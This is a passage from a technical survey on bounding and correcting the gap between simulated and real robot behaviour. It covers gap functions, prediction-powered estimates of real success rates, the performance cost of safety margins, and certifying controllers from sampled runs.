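In the work of Sangeerth and colleagues, every gap is between a simple model and a detailed simulator. A controller that allows for this gap is safe on a real robot only if the simulator is accurate, which the studies assume but do not test. In principle, if a second function bounded the difference between the simulator and the hardware, the engineer could add the two functions and design for the sum, which would bound the difference between the simple model and the hardware by the triangle inequality.

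Measuring that second function is much harder. For this method, the system must start exactly at each grid point, which takes one command in a simulator. An engineer could hold a real pendulum at thousands of angles but would struggle to give it a chosen speed at each. Nobody can place a walking robot in mid-stride. Akella and colleagues showed that random sampling on hardware is feasible, but a fraction of new cases can still exceed the resulting bound.

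The grids also grow very quickly with the number of state variables. At the finest spacing, the pendulum needs about a million combinations of state and torque, and the researchers report that collecting the data and fitting the formula took 1.9 hours. The TurtleBot has one more state variable, a much larger area and 441 possible inputs. A full grid at the stated spacing would take about 270 billion simulator steps. Finishing in the reported 7.3 hours would require about ten million steps a second, so the team must have sampled more sparsely or taken a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe. For example, they could reasonably have measured at a single position, because an empty, level floor is the same everywhere.

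The number of cells in the controller's own grid also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ait Si and colleagues used 12,800 cells for two variables and 720,000 for three. At 100 cells per variable, six variables would need a trillion. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025) describe symbolic approaches as computationally feasible for smaller systems. Bai and colleagues, however, applied their local updates to a quadrotor model with 12 state variables. For a robot with many joints, an engineer would probably have to follow Akella and colleagues in reducing the model to a few variables and counting the effects of everything left out as part of the gap.

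## Correcting simulated success rates with a few real trials

Symbolic control requires a model with only a few variables, and subtracting a safety margin requires a measured clearance. Both are usually unavailable for robot arms that work from camera images. The controller, called a policy, is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn images, often with an instruction such as "put the tomato into the box", into motor commands. No usable equations describe what the camera will see after the gripper nudges the tomato, and often the only specification is that the robot completes the task.

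Engineers then compare success rates, measuring the gap as the simulated rate minus the real one. They want an interval that contains the real rate with a stated confidence. Real trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene after each one, so engineers run only a few and the interval is wide. If a robot succeeds in 35 of 50 trials, its estimated true rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 13 points. Simulated trials are quick to run, but a thousand of them give a precise estimate of only the simulated rate.

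### Estimating the simulator's bias

Prediction-powered inference uses the real trials to correct the simulator. Scientists have used it to classify galaxies, where people label a few images carefully and software labels the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots in a method they call SureSim. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

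1. Draw scenes at random from the conditions the robot will face.
2. Run the policy in simulated copies of N of these scenes and average the results.
3. In n other scenes, run the policy both in simulation and on the real robot.
4. Subtract the simulated result from the real one in each pair. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
5. Add this average to the simulated average from step 2.

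The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because step 4 measures the same bias that step 2 contains. Its variance is

Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − simulated) / n,

and for reasonably large samples the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this to either side.

Suppose a team has 1,000 simulated runs, of which 76 per cent succeed, and 50 paired runs. In the pairs, the simulated robot succeeds 40 times and the real one 35 times, so the bias correction is −10 points and the estimate is 66 per cent. (The real runs alone give 70 per cent, but the simulator suggests that those 50 scenes were slightly easier than average.) The width of the interval depends on whether the two robots fail in the same scenes. Here are two simulators with identical success rates:

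| Outcome of the 50 pairs | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 34 | 28 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 6 | 12 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Both fail | 9 | 3 |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0 |
| Variance of real minus simulated | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 95% interval | 66% ± 10.3 | 66% ± 17.1 |

The 50 real runs on their own give a success rate of 70 per cent ± 12.7. Simulator A narrows the interval as much as 26 more real runs would. Simulator B widens it, because its random successes and failures add noise to every difference. More simulation hardly helps in either case. Even with unlimited runs, simulator A's interval would be ± 10.0, because the bias estimate would still come from only 50 pairs.

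Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. With these success rates, the correlation between real and simulated results must be above about 0.44.

A weight on the simulated results removes the danger of a wider interval. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated result by a number that they choose to minimise the variance, which then becomes

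(Var(real) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation. Simulator A gets a weight of 0.71 and an interval of ± 9.8. Simulator B gets a weight of zero, which leaves the real runs on their own. The formula also shows how much correlation it takes to save real work. With 1,000 simulated and 50 paired runs, a correlation of 0.3 narrows the interval by about 4 per cent, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.89.

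But the team has to estimate the weight and the variance from the same few pairs, and the estimates can be too optimistic. When Badithela and colleagues tested this method with one simulator standing in for reality, its intervals contained the true rate less often as they added simulations. SureSim instead uses a procedure valid for any number of trials, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1.

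### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. For the simulator, they generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Their scoring allowed partial credit, for example 0.5 for a grasp and 1 for the complete task. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations and a 90 per cent confidence level.

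| Policy | Extra simulations | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, the width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The simple variance formula implies that unlimited simulation could have saved almost half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, and much of the difference probably comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for small samples.

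The 60 evaluations of the diffusion policy required 300 robot runs, because each was the average of runs from five starting positions. Averaging helps the method because a diffusion policy is deliberately random, and Badithela and colleagues warn that single real and simulated runs from the same position are unlikely to agree closely. They used the same random seed for real and simulated runs and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different positions.

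In the experiment that saved nothing, π0 had an average real score of 0.98. The simulator had hardly any real failures to predict, and the failures it produced did not match the real ones. The same problem is likely to affect any policy good enough to deploy, because the benefit then depends entirely on whether the simulator predicts rare failures.

The experiment also does not meet the theorem's assumption that the paired and extra scenes come from the same population. The extra simulations used objects from a public library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the second experiment, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the library objects are harder, that difference is an error the interval doesn't allow for.

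### How much the pairs agree

The largest reduction in real trials comes from driving. Luo and colleagues reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections in each recording and its reconstruction. Across 138 such pairs, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995. Combining the pairs with 781 extra simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83 per cent. Real driving alone would have needed 807 samples for the same precision. A perfect simulator could have cut the variance by at most 85 per cent with the same ratio of simulations to pairs.

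*Sim2Val* compared how accurately a four-legged walking robot followed speed commands in 200 pairs of simulated and real tests. The correlation between the errors was only 0.07, so using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3 per cent. Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the pairs. In a version that used 40 pairs for training, the variance fell by 6 per cent. *Sim2Val* equates this improvement with 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the training pairs. Judging by the variances, 13 more real tests would have had the same effect.

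Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, remove the need to pair simulated runs with real ones. Their network predicts the real result from a description of the scene, and it can learn from older versions of the policy, other cities or unmatched simulations. They then use real runs held out from training to correct the network's average error. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38 per cent, at which point about 62 real runs could give the same precision as 100. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, which few robot teams have.

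Their own method uses simulation only to decide how to bet. To test whether the true success rate could be 90 per cent, the team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each real run at odds that would be fair if the rate were 90 per cent. Suppose the success rate in simulation is much lower, so the team bets on failure. With a suitable stake, each failure multiplies the money by 2.8 and each success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 90 per cent, the money stays level on average (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1), and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. After five failures and five successes, the team has 56 units, so it rules out 90 per cent. The interval consists of all the rates that such bets do not rule out.

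A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval stays valid, and the team can stop testing at any time. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of the methods they compared, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 real trials or fewer. That average excludes SureSim, because only one of their robot tasks had the pairs it needs. In two of the robot studies, the "simulators" were a range of invented averages and variances. Those gains show that the betting scheme is efficient, but they are weak evidence of the value of simulating the robot.

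### Rates, rankings and paths

An engineer may need only to know which of several policies is best. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose separate measures for these different purposes:

- The difference in success rates shows whether the simulator predicts how often a policy works. They square it, which hides whether the simulator was too optimistic or too pessimistic.
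- Rank violation shows whether the simulator puts policies in the right order.
- Trajectory divergence compares a set of simulated motions with a set of real ones, using standard statistical distances between samples.

Success rates and rankings depend on the task, because someone has to define success. Trajectory divergence ignores the task, so a large value may be harmless, as with the trajectory distances described earlier. Yang, Eppner and colleagues also suggest estimating the probability that the real success rate exceeds a required level, but they leave the experiments to later work.

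The usual measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation, comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure averages each policy's largest violation. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 55 per cent of real trials and in 40, 20 and 25 per cent of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the last two, whose real rates differ by 5 points, so the largest violations are 0, 5 and 5 and the average is 3.3 points. Swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to the average, and their order in the real trials may itself be due to chance.

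A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict their success rates poorly. In one task in *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies put away a marker in 48, 60 and 32 per cent of real trials, but in only 4, 20 and 0 per cent of simulated ones. The rank violation is zero, so a team using the simulator would choose the best of the three policies, but it would wrongly conclude that this policy succeeds less than half the time.

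Simulated and real success rates can agree well on average even when paired runs disagree too often to be useful. *SceneRig* (2026) reconstructs simulated scenes from single photographs. Across ten combinations of policy and task, its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.92, but individual runs had the same outcome only 69 per cent of the time. For pass/fail results, the variance of the difference is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the bias. With 31 per cent disagreement, unless the bias is more than about 24 percentage points, this variance exceeds 0.25, the largest variance that real pass/fail results can have. The unweighted correction would therefore probably have widened the interval.

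### What an average leaves out

Unlike a worst-case margin, the correction lets errors in opposite directions cancel. At GoMentum, a correction would have added 1.5 m to the simulated clearance, because the car kept that much more clearance on the track on average, whereas the largest difference gave a margin of 9.60 m. The method needs only a score for each run, not equations or a distance between traces. It also estimates the difference in pass rates, which the conformance test described earlier only bounds.

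But a success rate covers only what the score measures. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks and checked them separately from task completion. Between 6 and 21 per cent of successful runs broke a rule, for example by spilling or tipping something. Two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the rules. A team can apply prediction-powered inference to the violation rate instead of the success rate, though violations may be rarer than failures and harder to simulate.

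A success rate also leaves out how close each run came to failing. Averaging the clearance, as Luo and colleagues did for their car, recovers some of this information, but a good average can still include a few collisions. They suggest measures of the worst runs, such as CVaR, for future work.

An average over scenes can hide a dangerous one in the same way. A policy that succeeds 98 per cent of the time in nine kitchens and 18 per cent of the time in a tenth has an overall rate of 90 per cent. Separate estimates would reveal the problem in the tenth kitchen, but splitting 50 paired runs across ten kitchens leaves five for each and makes each interval roughly three times as wide. A team could narrow the intervals by training a network on data from all the kitchens, as in *X4Val*, and using each kitchen's own real runs only for the correction.

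The interval also applies to only one policy. A team that finds a real success rate of 66 per cent has no margin to design with, and it needs new real runs after retraining the policy. The size of the gap also doesn't show what to change. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 remedies on traffic-light controllers, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Delays in carrying out the controller's commands caused the greatest loss of performance, but the remedies recovered most of it. For some of the smaller gaps, every remedy made the controller perform worse than no remedy.

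## What caution costs in performance

The methods described so far produce different kinds of result, from a margin in metres to a corrected success rate. The table compares the methods and lists how much each margin reduced performance in the experiments.

| Method | What it compares | Does the specification enter the metric? | Data needed from the system | What the guarantee covers | Hardware? | What the margin cost |
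|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory distance, as tested by Ghosh and colleagues | Largest separation of paired traces | No | Whole paired runs | Any specification, for controllers like those sampled | No | Nearly half of the quadrotor's altitude band |
| SPEC, Ghosh and colleagues | Simulated clearance of runs that fail on the system | Yes | Pass/fail verdicts on whole runs | One family of tasks, except for a fraction ε of cases | No | A tenth of the same band |
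| Risk transfer, Cleaveland and colleagues | Risk on the model, plus the distance between paired traces | In the risk but not the distance | Whole paired runs | Average of the worst runs of one controller | No | No certificate for two underwater controllers that were safe |
| One-step gap, Akella and colleagues | Prediction error after one step | No | 100 to 600 single steps | Single steps | Yes | Not measured |
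| Gap functions, Sangeerth and colleagues | Prediction error for every state and input | No | Single steps on a grid | Every step in a detailed simulator | No | Some starting states |
| Track tests, Fremont and colleagues | Robustness of simulated and real runs | Yes | 23 track runs | None | Yes | A SPEC-style margin rejects four of five tests that passed in simulation |
| Corrected success rate, Badithela and colleagues | Scores of paired runs | Through the score | 60 paired evaluations | Average score of one policy | Yes | Gives no margin to design with |

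Only the one-step gap combines a design margin, a statistical guarantee and tests on real robots, but nobody measured how much that margin reduced performance. Researchers nearly always report the size of a margin, but they report much less often what the machine could no longer do because of it.

### Measuring the cost

A margin is conservative if it rules out things that the system could have done safely. An engineer can measure this in three ways:

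- Tasks declared infeasible: of the tasks that some controller can complete on the system, the share for which no controller passes the tightened test.
- Lost starting states: the same share, counted over starting states for a single task.
- Longer routes or lower speed: the extra distance, time or energy compared with the best controller that is safe on the system.

In the two-state linear example of Ghosh and colleagues, using trajectory distance makes about five-sixths of the feasible tasks appear infeasible, while using SPEC rules out none of them.

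The performance lost to caution has to be measured against what is safe on the system, because passing the untightened test does not guarantee safety. For example, the pendulum margin of Sangeerth and colleagues rightly removed a starting state from which the original controller failed. Distinguishing necessary rejections from needless ones requires knowing the true safe set, which researchers can compute when the "system" is a known set of equations. On hardware, someone has to run the rejected plans to see whether they fail.

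### A gap and a detour

Suppose a robot can take a 10 m route through a gap, with 0.4 m of clearance on each side, or a 16 m detour through open space. With a margin of 0.3 m it can still take the short route, so the margin adds no distance. With a margin of 0.45 m it has to take the detour, which is 60 per cent longer.

Trip length jumps at a margin of 0.4 m and is constant on either side. Reducing the margin from 0.45 m to 0.41 m saves no distance, but reducing it further to 0.39 m shortens every trip by 6 m. A percentage improvement in a metric is therefore a poor guide to performance unless the thresholds are also known.

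Some detours are necessary. The extra 6 m is needed for safety if the robot really does stray by up to 0.42 m, but not if it never strays by more than 0.25 m.

Even a real risk of crashing may not justify the detour. If a crash is as bad as 2,000 m of extra driving, the detour is worthwhile only if more than 0.3 per cent of trips through the gap would end in a crash. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent takes about 1,000 trips without a crash.

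### Where the excess comes from

**A metric that ignores the specification** can make the margin larger than the task requires. Suppose the 0.45 m is a trajectory distance that comes mostly from the robot running early or late. Only sideways error matters in the gap, and it never exceeds 0.25 m. SPEC or the robustness gap would then give a margin of at most 0.25 m, and the robot could take the short route. But the engineer would have to measure again whenever the task changed.

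Using one margin for all situations can be too cautious, because the robot may stray by 0.45 m only at its full speed of 0.5 m/s. If the error is proportional to speed, it is 0.36 m at 0.4 m/s, and the robot can fit through the gap with that margin. Slowing down for the 2 m around the gap makes the trip take 21 seconds instead of 20, while the detour takes 32. But the engineer then needs enough data at each speed and a bound that holds at both speeds.

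**A demanding ε.** Suppose the sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The margin then depends on how many trips may exceed it:

| Trips allowed to exceed the margin | Margin (m) | Route (m) | Runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.26 | 10 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 10 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.39 | 10 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.44 | 16 | 299,572 |

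A larger ε gives a smaller margin but more failures. The margins in the table assume that the engineer knows the distribution. If the engineer instead uses the largest error in 29,956 runs as the margin, it will typically be about 0.42 m, and the robot will take the detour even though 0.39 m would have been enough. With more runs, the engineer could discard the few largest errors and get closer to 0.39 m.

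Inequalities that add up separate worst cases can overstate the total error. Suppose three independent, normally distributed errors each stay within 0.1 m in 95 per cent of runs. Adding the bounds guarantees only that the total error stays within 0.3 m in at least 85 per cent of runs, when it actually stays within 0.17 m in 95 per cent of them.

The stochastic gap function of Sangeerth and colleagues contains several such sums. To cover states between grid points, they add the largest slope of the model to the largest slope of the simulator's average. Suppose the model moves a robot forward by 0.010 m per step and the simulator moves it by 0.012 m, wherever it starts. The gap is 0.002 m everywhere, so it needs no correction between grid points. But each next position has a slope of 1 with respect to the starting position, so at their TurtleBot's grid distance of 0.0087 the two slopes add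 0.0174 m to the bound, nearly nine times the gap. Their earlier method avoids this by bounding the slope of the difference directly.

Measuring the final quantity directly avoids the excess that comes from measuring its parts separately and adding them. But the engineer gives up a proof whose pieces can be reused, and usually needs new runs for each controller.

### The gap changes when the controller changes

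A tightened controller visits different states from the old one. If the robot takes the detour because of a gap measured on the short route, it may cross a polished floor where its wheels slip more and nobody has measured the gap. Measuring the gap there may send the robot back to the short route, so repeated redesign is not guaranteed to converge.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study this problem for a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car keeps a margin around the pedestrian's predicted path, but a smaller margin changes how the car drives, and hence how the pedestrian walks. Their method works in rounds:

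1. Start with a margin known to be large enough.
2. Run the current controller many times and use the conformal rule to find q, the margin it actually needed.
3. Calculate how much the next change of controller could alter the pedestrian's path.
4. Add that amount to q, redesign the controller with the new margin, and repeat.

Step 3 depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. They resolve this by assuming that the pedestrian's path shifts by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the margin. If q is below the old margin, the new one is

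r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

In their test with simulated quadcopters, the first margin was 8 m, q was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The margin therefore fell to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m in the next round, rather than straight to 1.31 m. After a few rounds it settled near 1 m, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68.

In the pedestrian simulation, the margin was meant to hold in 90 per cent of runs. When the researchers recalibrated without step 3, it held in almost none of the early runs, then recovered as the controller stopped changing. With step 3, it held throughout and settled near 0.78 m.

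The quadcopter test is weaker evidence for the correction because there were no collisions with or without it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The margin settled at κ = 0.6, but their convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires κ to be below one third.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for feedback controllers. Other methods give weaker guarantees. According to a summary in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one method guarantees that repeated calibration converges under certain conditions, but not that the margin holds after each redesign. Another controls only the long-run average rate of violations.

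SPEC partly avoids the problem because it already takes the maximum over every controller that could pass the tightened test. A simpler precaution, which works with any method, is to freeze the final controller and measure the gap again before relying on it.

### Choosing the best of many controllers

Sampled guarantees usually assume that the engineer chose the controller before seeing the test results. As before, a controller that fails in more than a fraction ε of cases passes N runs with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. If the engineer tests K controllers on the same runs, the chance that at least one bad controller passes is at most K times as large. To keep it below β, the engineer needs

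N ≥ ln(K/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, one controller needs 299 runs without a failure, ten need 528 and a thousand need 986. Considering more controllers requires relatively few extra runs because the number of runs, N, grows only with the logarithm of the number of controllers, K. But K must include every controller the engineer tried, even those discarded.

The engineer also has to draw up the list without looking at the runs. Learning only that a candidate failed does no harm, because the engineer could have decided in advance what to try next after a failure. But if the engineer studies the failed runs and adjusts the controller to pass them, the next candidate depends on the test data and the formula no longer applies.

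Akella's thesis treats controller design as a search for the controller with the best verified risk bound, where one better than, say, 90 per cent of the alternatives is good enough. Sampling 29 candidates at random is enough to include one of the best 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Testing all 29 on the same scenarios, with ε and β as before, takes 634 runs without a failure.

The correction also covers an engineer who picks the fastest controller that passes, because the guarantee holds for all K at once. The sampled version of SPEC does not protect against this. If 1 in 100 approved controllers crashes, a random choice has a 1 per cent chance of being bad. But if the controller that crashes is also the fastest, perhaps because it cuts corners, an engineer who wants speed will choose it every time. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a designer could pick from the set of approved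 controllers without recomputing the metric, which is safe with the exact value of SPEC but not with an estimate based on randomly chosen controllers.

Fresh test data solve both problems. If the engineer tests only the final choice on new runs, 299 runs are enough, regardless of how many candidates the engineer considered or why they chose this one. If that candidate fails and the engineer tries another, the second test needs new runs, and β must be divided between the two tests.

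Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed to tell which of two policies performs better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that checks the evidence as results come in and accepts partial scores as well as pass/fail outcomes. On existing sets of robot trials, it needed up to 70 per cent less evaluation than methods with a fixed number of trials.

### Designing and certifying with the same runs

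Fresh test data have a cost of their own, because the runs held back for testing can't improve the design. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to use every run for both purposes:

1. Start with an initial controller and N recorded cases, such as random disturbances.
2. Test the controller on all the cases outside a set T, which is empty at first.
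3. If any of them fail, move the worst one into T and redesign the controller using only the cases in T.
4. Repeat until every case outside T passes.

The guarantee depends on k, the number of cases in T at the end. Those k cases alone determine the final controller, so the other N − k act as a test set that the controller has passed. Because the engineer didn't choose T in advance, the guarantee needs a selection correction like the one above, with each possible set of k cases treated as a candidate and K equal to the number of such sets. Paccagnan and colleagues use a formula that gives a much tighter bound. For N = 600, k = 11 and 99.9 per cent confidence, their upper bound on the failure rate is about 5 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent from the simple correction.

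They tested the method on an oscillator, using 2,000 simulated end states to draw a region that should contain future ones. For the same certified probability, the region had a median area of 0.362, compared with 0.410 for conformal prediction and 0.406 for a held-out test set. Because the region is about 11 per cent smaller, any design that has to avoid it needs a smaller margin. The comparison favoured the other two methods, since each could use the best of nine ways to split the data without correcting for that selection.

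#### A spacecraft landing

Kong, Donovan and colleagues applied this to a simulated spacecraft descending under engine power, with uncertain gravity, in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (July 2026). Covariance steering designs a controller that guides both the average path and the spread of paths around it. It needs a linear model, but the detailed simulator is nonlinear. Whenever the controller failed in the simulator, they tightened the limits on the linear model and redesigned the controller. Depending on the kind of failure, they moved the safety boundaries inwards, lowered the thrust limit or reduced the permitted spread at landing.

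They added simulator runs in batches of 100 until the certified upper bound on the failure rate fell below 5 per cent. After 600 runs, the bound was 4.9 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. On 1,000 new runs, the final controller failed 3.1 per cent of the time. The untightened controller, designed for a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, failed 9.6 per cent of the time.

By the standard binomial calculation, those 1,000 new runs alone would certify the final controller only to about 5.2 per cent at the same confidence. The original 600 runs gave a slightly better bound and were also used to design the controller.

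Kong and colleagues point out that the engineer has to fix the tightening rules before seeing the certification runs. Tuning the rules on those runs invalidates the bound unless the engineer corrects for it, so they recommend tuning on a separate batch of runs.

They also say that choosing the best bound from S batches requires replacing the error probability δ with δ/S, but that stopping at the first acceptable bound needs no correction. However, stopping there is also a choice between batches, so over six batches the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. With the correction, the bound at 600 runs would be slightly above 5 per cent, and they would have needed more runs to meet their target.

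The certificate applies to the simulator, not to a real spacecraft. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of paired runs in which the simulation passes and the real system fails. Simulation alone can't measure that share. The paper also doesn't report how much extra control effort the tightened controller's caution requires.

### A better model or a larger margin

Some engineers would improve the model before adding any margin, and *R2S-EGO* (2026) shows how much that can help. It trained policies for a humanoid robot in two digital reconstructions of a scene with a chair. Policies from the poorer reconstruction succeeded in 87.2 per cent of simulated trials but only 10 per cent of real ones. Policies from the better one succeeded in 97.6 and 82.5 per cent. There were only 40 real trials for each, but the difference is too large to be chance. A safety margin could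 have ruled out the policies from the poorer reconstruction, but it couldn't have made them work on the real robot.

Kong and colleagues used a rough, linear model because it is very hard to obtain guarantees when designing a controller directly on a complex simulator. A rough model was also enough in the one-step experiments, and even the best model leaves some gap to measure.

Caution during training doesn't always make a robot slower, either. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes training robots in simulations with widely varied conditions. The resulting policies often had lower success rates in simulation than in reality, but they completed real tasks faster than the policy they started from. Several competing methods did well in simulation but did not transfer reliably to reality.

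I think the choice should depend on what the error consists of. Suppose the 0.45 m in the route example is a steady drift of 0.2 m to the left plus random errors of up to 0.25 m. Adding the drift to the model lets the controller compensate for it, which reduces the margin to 0.25 m and makes the short route usable. A more detailed model won't remove truly random errors, so the margin has to cover the remaining 0.25 m unless better hardware reduces it.

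### Choosing a method

1. Plan the task with no margin, then with the largest margin that might be necessary. If the plan is the same, the crudest valid metric will do, so go to step 6.
2. If the task is fixed, measure the gap against its specification. Use the robustness gap if the real clearance is measurable, and SPEC if only pass/fail verdicts are available. If tasks change often, use a one-step gap or a trajectory distance.
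3. If the error varies greatly with place or speed, measure it separately for each. A full gap function is practical only for a model with few variables.
4. If repeated runs of the same test differ widely, bound a percentile or the CVaR instead of the worst case.
5. If there is no usable model or measure of clearance, as with a camera-guided arm, estimate the real success rate and accept or reject the whole policy.
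6. Freeze the controller and test it on the real system with fresh runs, under the conditions in which it will work.
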